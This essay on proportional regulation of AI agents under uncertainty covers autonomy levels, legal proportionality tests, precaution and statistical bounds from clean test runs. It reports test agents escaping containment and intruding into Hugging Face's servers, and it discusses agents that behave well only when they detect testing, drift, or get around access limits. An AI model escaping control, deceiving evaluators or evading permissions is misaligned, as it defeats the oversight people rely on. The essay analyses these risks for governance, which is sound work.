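# Proportional AI oversight under uncertainty, and when a system should be banned outright

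## What the question means

Proportional AI oversight is the idea that the less well society can bound the harm an AI system might do, the less the system should be allowed to do on its own, down to nothing. A bound is a justified upper limit on how often, or how badly, a system will cause harm under stated conditions. The idea combines two older ones. Courts use a proportionality test to decide whether a state restriction goes too far. The precautionary principle, which developed in environmental policy, lets the state restrict an activity before anyone has proven it harmful.

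Doubt about how a system will behave matters more for some systems than for others. Nobody can be certain how a spam filter will sort the next message. It may put a wanted email in the junk folder or an unwanted one in the inbox, but these mistakes are familiar and the recipient can usually correct them. An AI agent is a program that plans and takes actions towards a goal. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, according to International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The episode lasted about two and a half days, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side only on July 19, six days after the intrusion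 ended. Engineers could not predict how either system would handle a new situation, but the agents could act on other people's machines without anyone approving the steps.

### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theorists distinguish between risk, uncertainty and ignorance, as defined in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but have no meaningful or precise probabilities for them. Under ignorance, they do not know all the possible outcomes. The spam filter is a case of risk because its maker can run it on a million old messages and count the errors. An agent that may use any tool it finds is closer to a case of ignorance because there is no obvious end to the list of things it might do.

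Uncertainty and ignorance cause the same trouble for someone deciding what to permit, and regulators commonly use one word for both. Risk is possible harm whose likelihood and severity people can estimate. Under uncertainty, they cannot estimate with confidence how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, or what kinds of harm to expect. Most real cases lie in between. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people typically have a vague sense of the likelihoods, but not enough to put precise numbers on them. Uncertainty also differs from great danger. The state can ban a system with a well-measured and terrible record on the evidence, so the hard case is a system with hardly any record.

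Research can reduce some uncertainty. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) describes how a regulator might do this. Evaluators start with cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions. A model that clearly fails simplified tasks is unlikely to succeed at the real ones, so a failure can be enough to rule out elevated risk. If the results are inconclusive or worrying, the evaluators move on to longer and more realistic tasks until they have enough confidence in their estimate.

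Other uncertainty may persist despite testing. Amodio's *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* contrasts environmental law, which came to accept uncertainty as a lasting feature of complex systems, with AI governance, which usually treats it as a temporary lack of data. She argues that even a perfect understanding of an algorithm's design would not reveal all its effects, because some appear only once people use the system in a social setting. She draws on the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who in 1972 gave the name "trans-science" to questions that can be asked of science but that science cannot answer. Her argument is theoretical and does not settle which questions about AI are of this kind. A temporary restriction gives researchers time to reduce uncertainty through testing, but if testing cannot remove it, a restriction that lasts "until the science is settled" is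 effectively permanent.

### Capability, autonomy and oversight

Capability is how well a system performs its tasks, and autonomy is how much it may do without a person approving each step. The two are easy to confuse, partly because most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes in a review of the field. A high score on a coding test is evidence of coding skill, but it doesn't show how often the system will stop to ask for approval.

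*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, which a developer can make separately from decisions about capability. The paper takes a single example agent and a single request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and varies only the role of the user. The same can be done with a system that knows how to repair a faulty server:

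1. It answers a question about the fault.
2. It writes the repair command, and a person decides whether to run it.
3. It runs the commands itself, after a person has approved each one.
4. It works alone within set limits, while a person watches and can stop it.
5. It works for days across many machines with nobody watching.

The knowledge is the same on every rung. What changes is the number of moments at which a person could catch a mistake.

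Oversight means the checks that people keep over a system: testing before release, and approval, monitoring and shutdown while it is in use. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) states that a system gains autonomy only as outside direction or oversight becomes less frequent or weaker. The paper also suggests that agents which only carry out a fixed workflow may need little oversight, while those which act independently may need more rigorous safety verification and monitoring. These two statements are in some tension, which eases when the checks are separated by when they happen. A person who doubts a command can refuse it on the third rung, but nobody is there to refuse on the fifth, so the people who release the system have to resolve most of their doubts beforehand or build in monitoring that works without step-by-step approval.

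*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes two scales for an organisation that deploys agents, one for what an agent is technically able to do and one for how much autonomy the organisation allows it. The first informs the second but does not determine it. This separation works only while agents stay within the limits set for them. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents were capable enough to leave their test environment without permission. A United Nations scientific panel, whose first report Hindustan Times describes, uses the term "loss of control" for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An organisation that limits a system's autonomy therefore also needs evidence that the system will stay within the limit.

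### The proportionality test

Once a government decides to restrict something, those who lose by the restriction may go to court. In many legal systems the court then applies a proportionality test. Reed (2026), in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*, sets out the version that British courts use, which he himself adapted from Canadian case law as a judge of the UK Supreme Court. It has four steps:

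1. Legitimate aim: is the objective important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Suitability: is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
3. Necessity: could the state have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the objective?
4. Balancing: do the effects on the people restricted outweigh the good that the measure is likely to do?

European Union law usually folds the first step into the second and speaks of measures that are suitable, necessary and balanced.

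A German case about sweets illustrates the test. A 1975 statute banned the sale of foods that shoppers might confuse with chocolate by their look, taste or smell. Quimbee's *Chocolate Candy Case* recounts that an association against unfair competition invoked the statute against a Mr O., whose company made Easter and Christmas figures out of chocolate-coated puffed rice. He lost in a federal court and took his case to the Federal Constitutional Court, which decided it in 1980. Protecting shoppers from deception was a legitimate aim, and a sales ban would serve it. But the court held the ban disproportionate at the third step, because a duty to label the sweets would have protected shoppers just as well while restricting the maker less.

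The judges could reach that answer because the harm, a disappointed shopper, was small and familiar, and anyone can judge whether a label would prevent it. Suppose instead that a government bans a type of agent, and the developer argues that monitoring would work as well. To compare the two measures, a court has to know roughly what the agent would do under monitoring, and nobody may know that. The balancing step has the same problem, because the benefit of a ban depends on the harm it prevents.

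Balancing still matters. Reed cites Beverley McLachlin, a Canadian chief justice, who reasoned that the first three steps concern the law's purpose, and only the fourth takes full account of how severely the measure hurts people. Without the fourth step, a state could justify almost any burden by choosing an important enough aim, such as preventing catastrophe, and showing that nothing milder would achieve it.

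A court applying the test may not simply replace the government's view with its own. Reed stresses that courts give weight to the balance the authority struck, depending on the authority's competence and constitutional role. Legislators may also pass general rules that produce harsh results in individual cases. A ban on a whole class of systems is therefore not disproportionate merely because one system in the class would have been harmless.

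### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle started as a reaction to regulatory failures. For example, regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos because there was no scientific proof that it caused lung disease, and by the time the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The principle has many formulations, two of which have become the standard examples.

The weak form of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference produced in 1992. Under it, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The choice of measure is left open. Because the rule covers only cost-effective measures, costs still count, and the weak form fits fairly easily with a proportionality test.

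The strong form of the precautionary principle comes from a 1998 meeting at Wingspread of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. Their statement puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than the public, so the proponent loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Critics have objected that this would halt all progress, since nobody can prove with absolute certainty that something is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misconception, because the proponent only has to prove safety up to some threshold, where previously the opponent had to prove harm up to some threshold. That answers the objection, but the dispute then becomes how high to set the threshold, and a government that sets it high enough has banned the activity without saying so.

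Some accounts add a second claim to strong precaution. Penn State's *The Precautionary and Risk Based Principles* describes the strong version as one in which the costs of preventive action do not count at all. A government can accept the reversed burden without disregarding costs, and only the disregard of costs contradicts the balancing step. The philosopher Daniel Steel builds proportionality into precaution itself. On his account, a precaution must be consistent, meaning that the same principle must not also count against it, and regulators should choose the least costly of the consistent precautions. Consistency can be hard to achieve. If hospitals came to depend on an AI system, switching it off might also threaten serious harm of unknown size, and a principle that condemned both keeping the system and switching it off would give no guidance.

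### What a ban can cover, and how it can end

Precaution does not automatically mean prohibition, a point Amodio takes from the science-policy scholar Andy Stirling. Prohibitions also differ from one another in two ways that public debate tends to blur.

Bans differ in the activity they cover. A ban on development forbids building the system, a ban on sale forbids putting it on the market, and a ban on use forbids some or all ways of operating it. The German sweets law covered only sale, so people could still make and eat puffed-rice rabbits. With AI, this choice can determine whether a ban covers the danger at all. An internal research prototype carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion during the developer's own tests, so a ban on sale would not have applied to it.

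They also differ in what can lift them, and in who then has to come forward with evidence.

| Form | What lifts the restriction | Who has to bring evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Nothing short of a change in the law; no safeguard or licence is enough | Whoever wants the law changed |
| Moratorium | A set date, or a stated condition | At a set date, a state that wants to renew it; under a condition, whoever says the condition is met |
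| Prior approval | An authority accepts evidence that the system is safe enough | The developer, for each system |
| Conditional permission | The activity is lawful from the start, under set safeguards | Usually the state, if it wants to tighten or withdraw the permission |

A moratorium that ends "when the technology is shown to be safe" looks much like prior approval, but it holds back a whole class of systems until someone answers a general question. Under prior approval, each developer can apply as soon as its own evidence is ready. IISD's *The Precautionary Principle*, an explainer from a sustainable-development institute, notes that opponents of the principle cite some countries' moratoriums on genetically modified organisms as over-regulation.

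### Two rules for missing evidence

Suppose a developer wants to run an agent for a week with open access to the internet, and neither the developer nor the regulator can estimate how likely it is to break into other people's systems. Whether the agent may run then depends on who has the burden of proof. Under an ordinary proportionality test, the state has to show that a ban would prevent a real harm and that monitoring would not do as well. Because it has no such evidence, it cannot ban the agent. Strong precaution instead requires the developer to show that the agent is safe enough, and the agent may not run because the developer has no evidence either.

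Who bears the burden of proof also affects how long evidence stays missing. A developer who must show that a product is safe has a reason to investigate its risks, while one whose product counts as safe until proven otherwise may prefer not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this argument from the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri. She suggests dividing the burden, so that those who want a restriction provide at least some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and those who want to go ahead provide specified information about the activity. That would protect the maker of puffed-rice sweets from a ban based only on a hunch, but still require the developer of an AI agent to test it.

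Authorities in the European Union must follow both principles, so they cannot simply choose one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the European Commission's position that proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis", and cites a ruling of the EU's General Court that gives public health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests. Neither specifies how much more weight these concerns should get, and constitutional lawyers have proposed a formula for weighing uncertain facts that is meant to be more exact. For AI evaluations, Mougan and colleagues reconcile the principles by giving considerable weight to continued testing until confidence in the risk estimate is adequate. This is sensible when testing can reduce the uncertainty. Otherwise it only postpones the decision, and the outcome depends on whether the agent may run in the meantime.

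## Permitting only as much autonomy as can be bounded

A regulator who cannot yet tell how much harm an agent might do does not have to choose between letting it run freely and switching it off. The agent can do the tasks for which someone has shown an upper limit on the harm, while the rest wait for more evidence. As a rule, this comes to four steps:

1. List the levels of autonomy at which the system could run.
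2. For each level, take the upper bound on harm that the evidence supports. A level without evidence has no bound.
3. Permit the highest level whose bound is within the tolerated limit.
4. If even the lowest useful level exceeds the limit, permit none.

If U(a) is the bound at autonomy level a and L is the tolerated limit, the system may run at the highest a for which U(a) ≤ L.

The rule restates the idea of proportional oversight and is not an argument for it. It leaves open what counts as harm and how much of it to tolerate, which testing cannot settle. It does make the burden of proof explicit. Missing evidence counts against the system, as under strong precaution, but only at the levels of autonomy where it is missing.

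Take again the system that repairs faulty servers. Suppose its owner tolerates ten bad repairs a day, all of which engineers can undo. The figures here are invented:

| What the system may do | Bound on bad repairs a day | Bound after ten times as many clean tests, or with a tenth of the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about the fault | 1 | 0.1 |
| Write a command for a person to run | 4 | 0.4 |
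| Run each command after a person approves it | 8 | 0.8 |
| Work alone within set limits while a person watches | 60 | 6 |
| Work for days with nobody watching | No bound | No bound |

Given the first evidence, the system may run commands only with approval. Ten times as much testing without a bad repair cuts each bound to a tenth, and the system may then work without approval while monitored. The owner can get the same result without new tests by limiting the system to a tenth of the repairs, since fewer runs mean fewer chances of a mistake. Neither change permits the highest level of autonomy, because nobody has tested the system at that level and so no bound exists. If a bad repair could permanently destroy data, and the owner tolerated only one such repair in a hundred days, the system could not run at all.

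The word "useful" in the last step matters for systems that have to be fast. Software that blocks fraudulent card payments must act in a fraction of a second, so a version that waits for a person's approval is useless. The lowest useful level of autonomy for this software is therefore high, and if the evidence does not support that level, the rule amounts to a ban.

Two papers describe similar rules. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, permit the widest access to a system that keeps expected risk within a regulator's maximum. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a working version for organisations that release AI answers without checking each one. Experts grade a sample of pilot answers. The method then compares several candidate release rules and picks the one that automates the most work while keeping the error rate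 within a set limit at a stated confidence. It tests all the candidates together so that the stated confidence still holds for the rule it picks.

### What a clean test record shows

If testers run a system n times and see no harmful event, the true rate of harm could still be above zero. Suppose each run causes harm with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n clean runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. This bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

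A small number of trials therefore can't rule out a high failure rate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. The number of trials needed also depends on how much confidence the regulator demands. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports that about 45 clean runs are enough to certify a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence, and that the number needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate nears the threshold.

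After 3,000 runs without a harmful event, the upper bound on the rate of harm is about 0.1% per run. That may be good enough for one person who uses the system once. But if the system runs a million times a day, the same record is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 1,000 harmful events a day.

Whether 1,000 events a day are tolerable depends on what each one does. If the system sets a server's memory limit wrongly, an engineer can restore the old setting, and the owner can tighten the limits on the system after a bad first day. If it deletes the only copies of patients' records, tightening the limits after the first day won't help the patients whose records are already lost.

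Testing rarely produces a low enough bound for irreversible harm. Suppose the tolerated limit is one harmful event in ten years at a million runs a day. The system would run about 3.65 billion times, so testers would need about 11 billion runs without a harmful event, which would take thirty years at the same pace. In general, testing at the pace of deployment has to last three times as long as the period it is meant to cover. The 3/n figure also bounds only the frequency of harm, not its severity. Limiting severity requires controls outside the system, such as a backup that the agent cannot delete or a cap on what it can spend.

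An organisation that lets an agent act alone after a few successes has only a very loose bound on how often the agent will fail. Taneja and Weber (2026) point out in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that ten clean approvals cannot rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. They calculate that operators who follow this common rule of thumb gather 3 to 15 times less evidence than their own stated risk tolerance requires. In their alternative, a program sorts the agent's commands into 33 classes, and the agent earns autonomy separately for each class of action on each resource. The agent can never act unattended in the 13 classes at or above a set severity, however clean its record.

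Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, the company whose program they describe, but they also report its weaknesses. When they rewrote dangerous commands in equivalent forms, the program detected an average of 52% of them across eight rewriting techniques. It missed every case where the agent downloaded a script in one command and ran it in another. A rule that some actions always need approval works only if the program detects those actions.

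### When the bound fails

The calculation assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble real use. It also assumes that testers recorded what they were looking for and how often they looked. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a failure rate reported as "0%" without the number of trials may not even mean that there were no failures, because the developer may have rounded it down.

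Real use can differ from testing in ways that are easy to overlook. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Testers commonly split the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position at each one. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the testers want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task in real use is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, a standard calculation allows 169 attempts in use. If the agent keeps its progress, the same test results allow only 10. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in use than in the test, which the test does not check.

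Correlated errors are a problem even when the conditions match. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. In an extreme case, whatever makes a system fail, such as a faulty data feed, would affect every run on the same day. Three thousand clean runs over three days would then count as only three independent trials, and the upper bound would be 63% instead of 0.1%.

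Correlation can also concentrate the harm in time. At a million runs a day, an average failure rate of 0.1% might mean 1,000 bad repairs every day, which engineers could handle. If failures are correlated, the same average might mean a million bad repairs on one day in a thousand, which would overwhelm them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that failures may become correlated in this way if essential institutions come to depend on shared models.

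A bound also goes out of date when the system changes. The legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that an agent's behaviour can drift through accumulated interactions even if nobody updates it. An agent may also recruit other agents that nobody tested. Deliberate changes can be more drastic. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 model for less than $200. A developer who updates a model every month therefore has to restart the count each time, or show that the change could not have affected the result.

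More testing helps with all of these problems if the tests are varied enough, but not if the system behaves differently when it detects a test. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, considers agents that act harmlessly when they recognise a test environment, and agents that act harmlessly until a set date, by which time they are already in use. A regulator would learn no more about how such an agent behaves in use from three million tests in which it did no harm than from 3,000. If the regulator cannot rule out such an agent, testing gives no valid bound, and the regulator has to rely on limits that hold whatever the agent tries to do.

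### Proposed limits on agents

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes to regulate agents by the number of actions they take in a row without a person intervening. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of, say, 99 actions carry a very low risk, agents may take 100. Longer sequences are prohibited until there is enough evidence that sequences of 100 also carry a very low risk. Developers would tell a regulator which actions the agent can take, how many it may take before a person intervenes, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe.

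He prefers this measure to the amount of computation used in training, which the EU's AI Act uses for some of its rules, because agents now gain much of their ability from reasoning while in use. His rule assumes that no single action can cause a catastrophe if the agent has acted safely until then. He would therefore ban any agent that could cause one with a single action, such as launching a nuclear weapon, no matter how short its sequences of actions.

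It is hard to show that *all* shorter sequences are safe. An agent with only 33 kinds of action can combine them in about 1.5 quadrillion ways over ten steps. Testers can try only a sample, so the evidence is again a 3/n-type bound, which can fail in the same ways. Osogami also suggests that the agent could count its own actions and stop at the limit, and he lists making agents stop reliably as an open question. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in July 2026 show why that question matters.

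Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want to measure the agent itself. They divide agency into three properties:

- Preference rigidity: how consistently the agent keeps its preferences across tasks.
- Independent operation: how far it proceeds without asking.
- Goal persistence: how steadily it pursues a goal when it meets obstacles.

Boddy and Joseph propose to read these properties from the model's internal activity and adjust them with "agency sliders". Regulators could then set different limits for different domains, and a ceiling above which nobody may develop or deploy an agent. The approach is attractive because an agent's internal activity might be harder for it to fake than its answers. But they have not yet tested the approach or said where the ceiling should be.

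The right setting for a domain is not obvious either. One suggestion is that an agent in critical infrastructure could have high goal persistence for reliability. That persistence would help when a sensor breaks, but it could also lead the agent to try to get around an access control.

Other proposals limit what an agent can reach. Computer security has long followed the principle of least privilege, under which each user or program gets only the permissions its task requires. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that this is not enough for agents, because they can combine their permissions. One agent may be unable to read confidential files but able to approve another agent's request to read them. Parisel measures how far an agent's permissions extend when combined with those of every agent it can influence. If that reach exceeds a threshold chosen by the organisation,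 security staff can add approval steps or redesign the permissions. The method sets no outright ban and does not measure how likely agents are to use their combined permissions.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, likewise avoid estimating what a system will do. Their reason is that researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level they become dangerous. They propose instead to limit the following:

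- Deployment context: the task, and the place where the system does it. Scanning old documents for an army is very different from choosing its targets.
- Affordances: the means of acting that the system has, such as internet access or an email account.
- Permissions: what it may do with those means. It might be able to read a social media site but not to post there.

Under this approach, a system gets only the autonomy its task needs. In most contexts this is a matter of degree, but certain deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, would be rejected regardless of the benefits and safeguards.

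Limits on what an agent can reach can bound how bad the harm gets even when nobody can estimate how often it will occur, so they are more useful than test records under deep uncertainty. They still depend on the agent staying within its permissions. Stix and colleagues expect that, in the longer term, economic pressure to give systems wider permissions will threaten their approach, as will systems capable enough to get around the limits or persuade people to lift them.

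### Harm through advice

One objection is that autonomy is the wrong thing to limit. A system that only answers questions has almost no autonomy, but it can do great harm through the people who use it. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about deliberate misuse, where the system may work exactly as intended. Users can also do harm by mistake. Osogami cites lawyers who filed a court document with fictitious cases generated by ChatGPT, and a professor who insisted on failing students because of ChatGPT's false answer that it had written their papers.

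When an AI system only makes recommendations, a person in theory makes the final decision, but Reed and colleagues warn that people may stop judging for themselves and approve whatever the system suggests. An organisation could then report a low level of autonomy even though the system in effect makes the decisions.

Including harm done through users in the bound for each level answers part of the objection. A dangerous adviser may then exceed the limit even at the lowest level, in which case it would not be permitted to run at all. Testers can estimate the harm from careless users by watching how people use the advice. A clean test record is much weaker evidence about malicious users, because the 3/n bound assumes that the questions in the test resemble the questions in use, and someone who wants to cause harm will look for a question that testers did not try.

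Limits on access address misuse more directly. Toh and Jain separate how capable a system may be from who may use it, and sort systems into three tiers. Anyone may download the systems in the lowest tier, which have deliberately limited capability. Users of the middle tier may have to register and identify themselves. Only vetted organisations may use the most capable systems, through services that record use and can cut off access.

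A system belongs to the highest tier that any one of its characteristics indicates, so a powerful advisory system can be in the top tier because of its capability alone. Nobody should build or deploy a system above a certain ceiling of capability under any conditions. Toh and Jain do not quantify this ceiling, and they concede that restricting access concentrates power and that some developers will publish their models anyway.

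These limits supplement a limit on autonomy rather than replace it, since an agent could still delete a vetted hospital's records. But a limit on autonomy can also depend on a limit on access. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can connect the model to tools and leave it running for days, whatever level of autonomy the regulator permitted.

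## The proportionality test when the facts are uncertain

Anyone who loses money or freedom because of a limit on autonomy or access can ask a court to strike it down. Suppose a developer challenges a ban on agents that work for days with open access to the internet, and argues that a licence with monitoring would be enough. The state would lose if it had to prove every fact behind the ban, but many courts accept less than proof. How much evidence they require depends on the step of the test and on what is at stake.

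### Missing facts at each step

In *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed restrictions that parliament had passed with limited knowledge. The rules applied wherever weekly new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 inhabitants for three days. With some exceptions, people had to stay at home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., and members of a household could meet only one person from outside it. The court rejected the complaints against both rules.

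Even the first step, legitimate aim, depends on facts, since protecting lives justifies a restriction only if something threatens them. The court checked whether parliament's assessment of the danger was "tenable", or defensible on the findings available at the time. Parliament had strong evidence, with more than 5,000 COVID-19 patients in intensive care and no reliable findings that the danger was minimal. With AI agents, the facts are already uncertain at this step, because experts disagree about whether the agents threaten many lives at all.

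Suitability is the easiest step for the state. Several medical and research bodies told the court that scientists still had limited knowledge of where, when and how people caught the virus. But the experts agreed that fewer contacts would mean fewer infections, and the court requires only that a measure may help achieve its aim. Parliament did not need clear empirical proof, and a measure does not become unsuitable because the forecast behind it later turns out wrong. A ban on long-running agents would probably pass too. Some developers might move abroad or ignore it, but the state would only have to show that the ban could reduce the danger.

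At the necessity step, uncertainty puts the person challenging the restriction at a disadvantage. A stricter measure fails this step only if a milder one is clearly just as effective in every respect. The maker of puffed-rice sweets showed this, but the developer of an agent cannot if nobody knows how many attacks the monitoring would miss. The British version is a little less demanding because monitoring could replace a ban even if it were slightly less effective, but the developer would still need some evidence of how well it works.

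A ban could therefore pass the first three steps even if little is known about the danger. At the fourth, a judge has to weigh the developer's loss, which is easy to see, against harm that may never happen.

### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has tried to show that judges can make this comparison rationally. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, writes it as a fraction:

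Wᵢ,ⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

The top of the fraction concerns the right the state restricts (i), such as the developer's freedom to do business, and the bottom concerns the right or interest the state wants to protect (j), such as people's lives.

- Iᵢ is the intensity of the interference with the restricted right. Iⱼ is how badly the protected interest would suffer if the state did not interfere.
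- Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the abstract weights, which express how much each side counts regardless of the case. The right to life, for example, weighs more than a general freedom to do as one likes.
- Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the reliability of the premises on each side. Rᵢ expresses how certain it is that the restriction will hurt the right as much as assumed, and Rⱼ how certain it is that the protected interest would suffer without it.
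- Wᵢ,ⱼ is the resulting weight of the restricted right in this particular case.

If the result is above 1, the right outweighs the interest and the restriction is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the restriction is justified. A result of exactly 1 is a tie, which leaves the decision to the legislature.

Alexy scores the intensity of an interference as 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. He counts compulsory health warnings as a light interference with the freedom of tobacco companies, and a total ban on tobacco products as a serious one. Abstract weights can use the same scale. He scores the reliability of premises as 1 if they are certain or reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible, and 1/4 if they are only not evidently false.

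The reliability values express numerically what Alexy calls the second law of balancing: the more heavily an interference with a right weighs, the more certain its premises must be. When a restriction is weighed against a serious danger and the abstract weights are equal, the premises needed to reach a tie depend on how severe the restriction is. A serious restriction needs reliable premises, a moderate one needs only plausible premises, and a light one needs only premises that are not evidently false.

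This conflicts with proportional oversight, because the second law allows a state that knows less about the danger to impose only milder limits, not tighter ones.

Alexy (2014), in *Principios formales*, lets parliament use uncertain premises but reduces their weight. He rejects the even stricter option of excluding them altogether because lawmakers in fields such as trade, security and environmental law hardly ever have premises that are certain. A parliament that had to wait for certainty could do very little.

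### A ban and a licence compared

Assume that the ban on long-running agents is a serious interference with the developer's freedom, and that this is certain. Assume also that the danger, such as an attack that shuts down hospitals, is serious but only plausible. With equal abstract weights, the ban gives:

(4 × 1) / (4 × 1/2) = 2

The ban fails. A licence that interferes only moderately with the developer's freedom gives:

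(2 × 1) / (4 × 1/2) = 1

This is a tie, so the legislature may require the licence.

The second result assumes that the licence would avert the whole danger. If it would prevent only moderate harm, the denominator falls to 2 × 1/2, the result rises to 2, and the licence also fails the test. A licence that burdens developers but does little for safety is disproportionate, even if it seems mild compared with a ban.

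The first calculation assumes equal abstract weights, which favours the developer. If life instead has an abstract weight of 4 and the developer's freedom a weight of 2, the result is (4 × 2 × 1) / (4 × 4 × 1/2) = 1, and the legislature may impose the ban. The ban's failure in the first calculation therefore depends on the assumption of equal weights.

The result also depends on which view of the danger the legislature may adopt. The Federal Constitutional Court once upheld a criminal ban on cannabis although science had not settled how dangerous the drug was. Alexy calculates the result under two views of the danger, treating the ban as a moderate interference. If it is plausible that the danger is great, the result is 2 / (4 × 1/2) = 1, and the ban stands. If it is plausible that the danger is slight, the result is 2 / (1 × 1/2) = 4, and the ban fails. Both views were plausible, so on his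 account parliament was free to adopt the view that the danger was great.

Uncertainty about an AI agent therefore affects the fraction in two ways. It makes the premises about the danger less reliable, which helps the developer. It also widens the range of plausible harms the legislature may choose from, which helps the state and brings the formula closer to proportional oversight. The second effect is small on the three-step scale, because even the end of civilisation cannot score more than 4.

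### When a catastrophe outranks other serious harms

Alexy also describes a finer scale that divides each of the three classes into three again. The nine values double at each step, from 1 for a trivial interference to 256 for the gravest. Serious interferences have the values 64, 128 and 256. His example of the extremes is life imprisonment for throwing a cigar stub into the street, which sets 256 against 1.

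A ban on one type of agent might belong at 64, since developers could still sell other AI systems. An attack that killed thousands of people would belong at 256. If the premises about the attack are plausible and the abstract weights are equal, the ban now passes:

| Intensity of the ban | Danger | Reliability of the premises about the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 256 | 1/2 | 1/2: the ban is justified |
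| 128 | 256 | 1/2 | 1: a tie, so the legislature decides |
| 256 | 256 | 1/2 | 2: the ban fails |
| 64 | 256 | 1/8 | 2: the ban fails |

The last row uses a finer scale for reliability too. Alexy mentions that this is possible, and the legal scholar Martin Borowski gives the values in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*. They halve at each step from 1 to 1/256. If the middle three values count as plausible, a plausible premise gets at most 1/8, and even the mildest of the three bans fails.

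A catastrophe that is only plausible can therefore justify a ban on long-running agents if the court grades harm finely and evidence coarsely. One argument for this is that the difference between a company losing income and thousands of people dying is much easier to see than the differences between nine grades of plausibility. But a coarse scale for evidence gives a far-fetched story about an AI catastrophe the same value as a warning based on repeated experiments, as long as both count as plausible. A court that wants to distinguish the two has a good reason to use the finer scale for both harm and evidence.

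Arguments about catastrophe may also rest on contested value judgments, such as the view that the constitution protects people who will live centuries from now. In his later paper, Alexy rates the reliability of factual and normative premises separately and multiplies the two ratings. If both kinds of premise are merely not evidently false, the product is 1/16, which removes nearly all the force of even the strongest reason.

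### The duty to protect life

Like the developer, the people whom an agent might kill have rights in the case. In Germany, their right to life can oblige the state to protect them. The Federal Constitutional Court confirmed in its pandemic decision that this duty can include precautions against harm to health. Constitutional lawyers therefore recognise two opposite limits, which Borowski calls the prohibition of excessive means and the prohibition of insufficient means. A state can break the law by regulating dangerous agents too little or too much.

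The second law of balancing therefore does not settle whether an uncertain danger justifies a ban. Under this law, the more severely a measure interferes with a right, the more certain its premises must be, so the developer can cite it against the ban. But permission also rests on an uncertain premise, that the agents will not kill anyone. If letting them run also counts as interfering with the right to life, the people in danger can cite the same law to demand better evidence of safety.

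The developer can reply that a state that leaves agents unregulated only fails to prevent harm that others cause, and does not itself kill anyone. Borowski agrees that acts and omissions differ fundamentally. A ban is a particular act that violates the developer's rights, and a court can strike it down. A duty to protect people is less specific, because the state can usually fulfil it in several ways and has to choose only one. A licence, a time limit on each run or a rule against open internet access might each be enough. On this reasoning, the duty would require a ban only if nothing milder protected people sufficiently, which is hard to show when nobody knows how the agents would behave under milder rules.

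The duty to protect sets the minimum level of regulation, and the developer's rights set the maximum. If the danger might be anything from negligible to catastrophic, these limits are far apart, and the legislature has a wide choice between them.

### How far courts defer to legislatures

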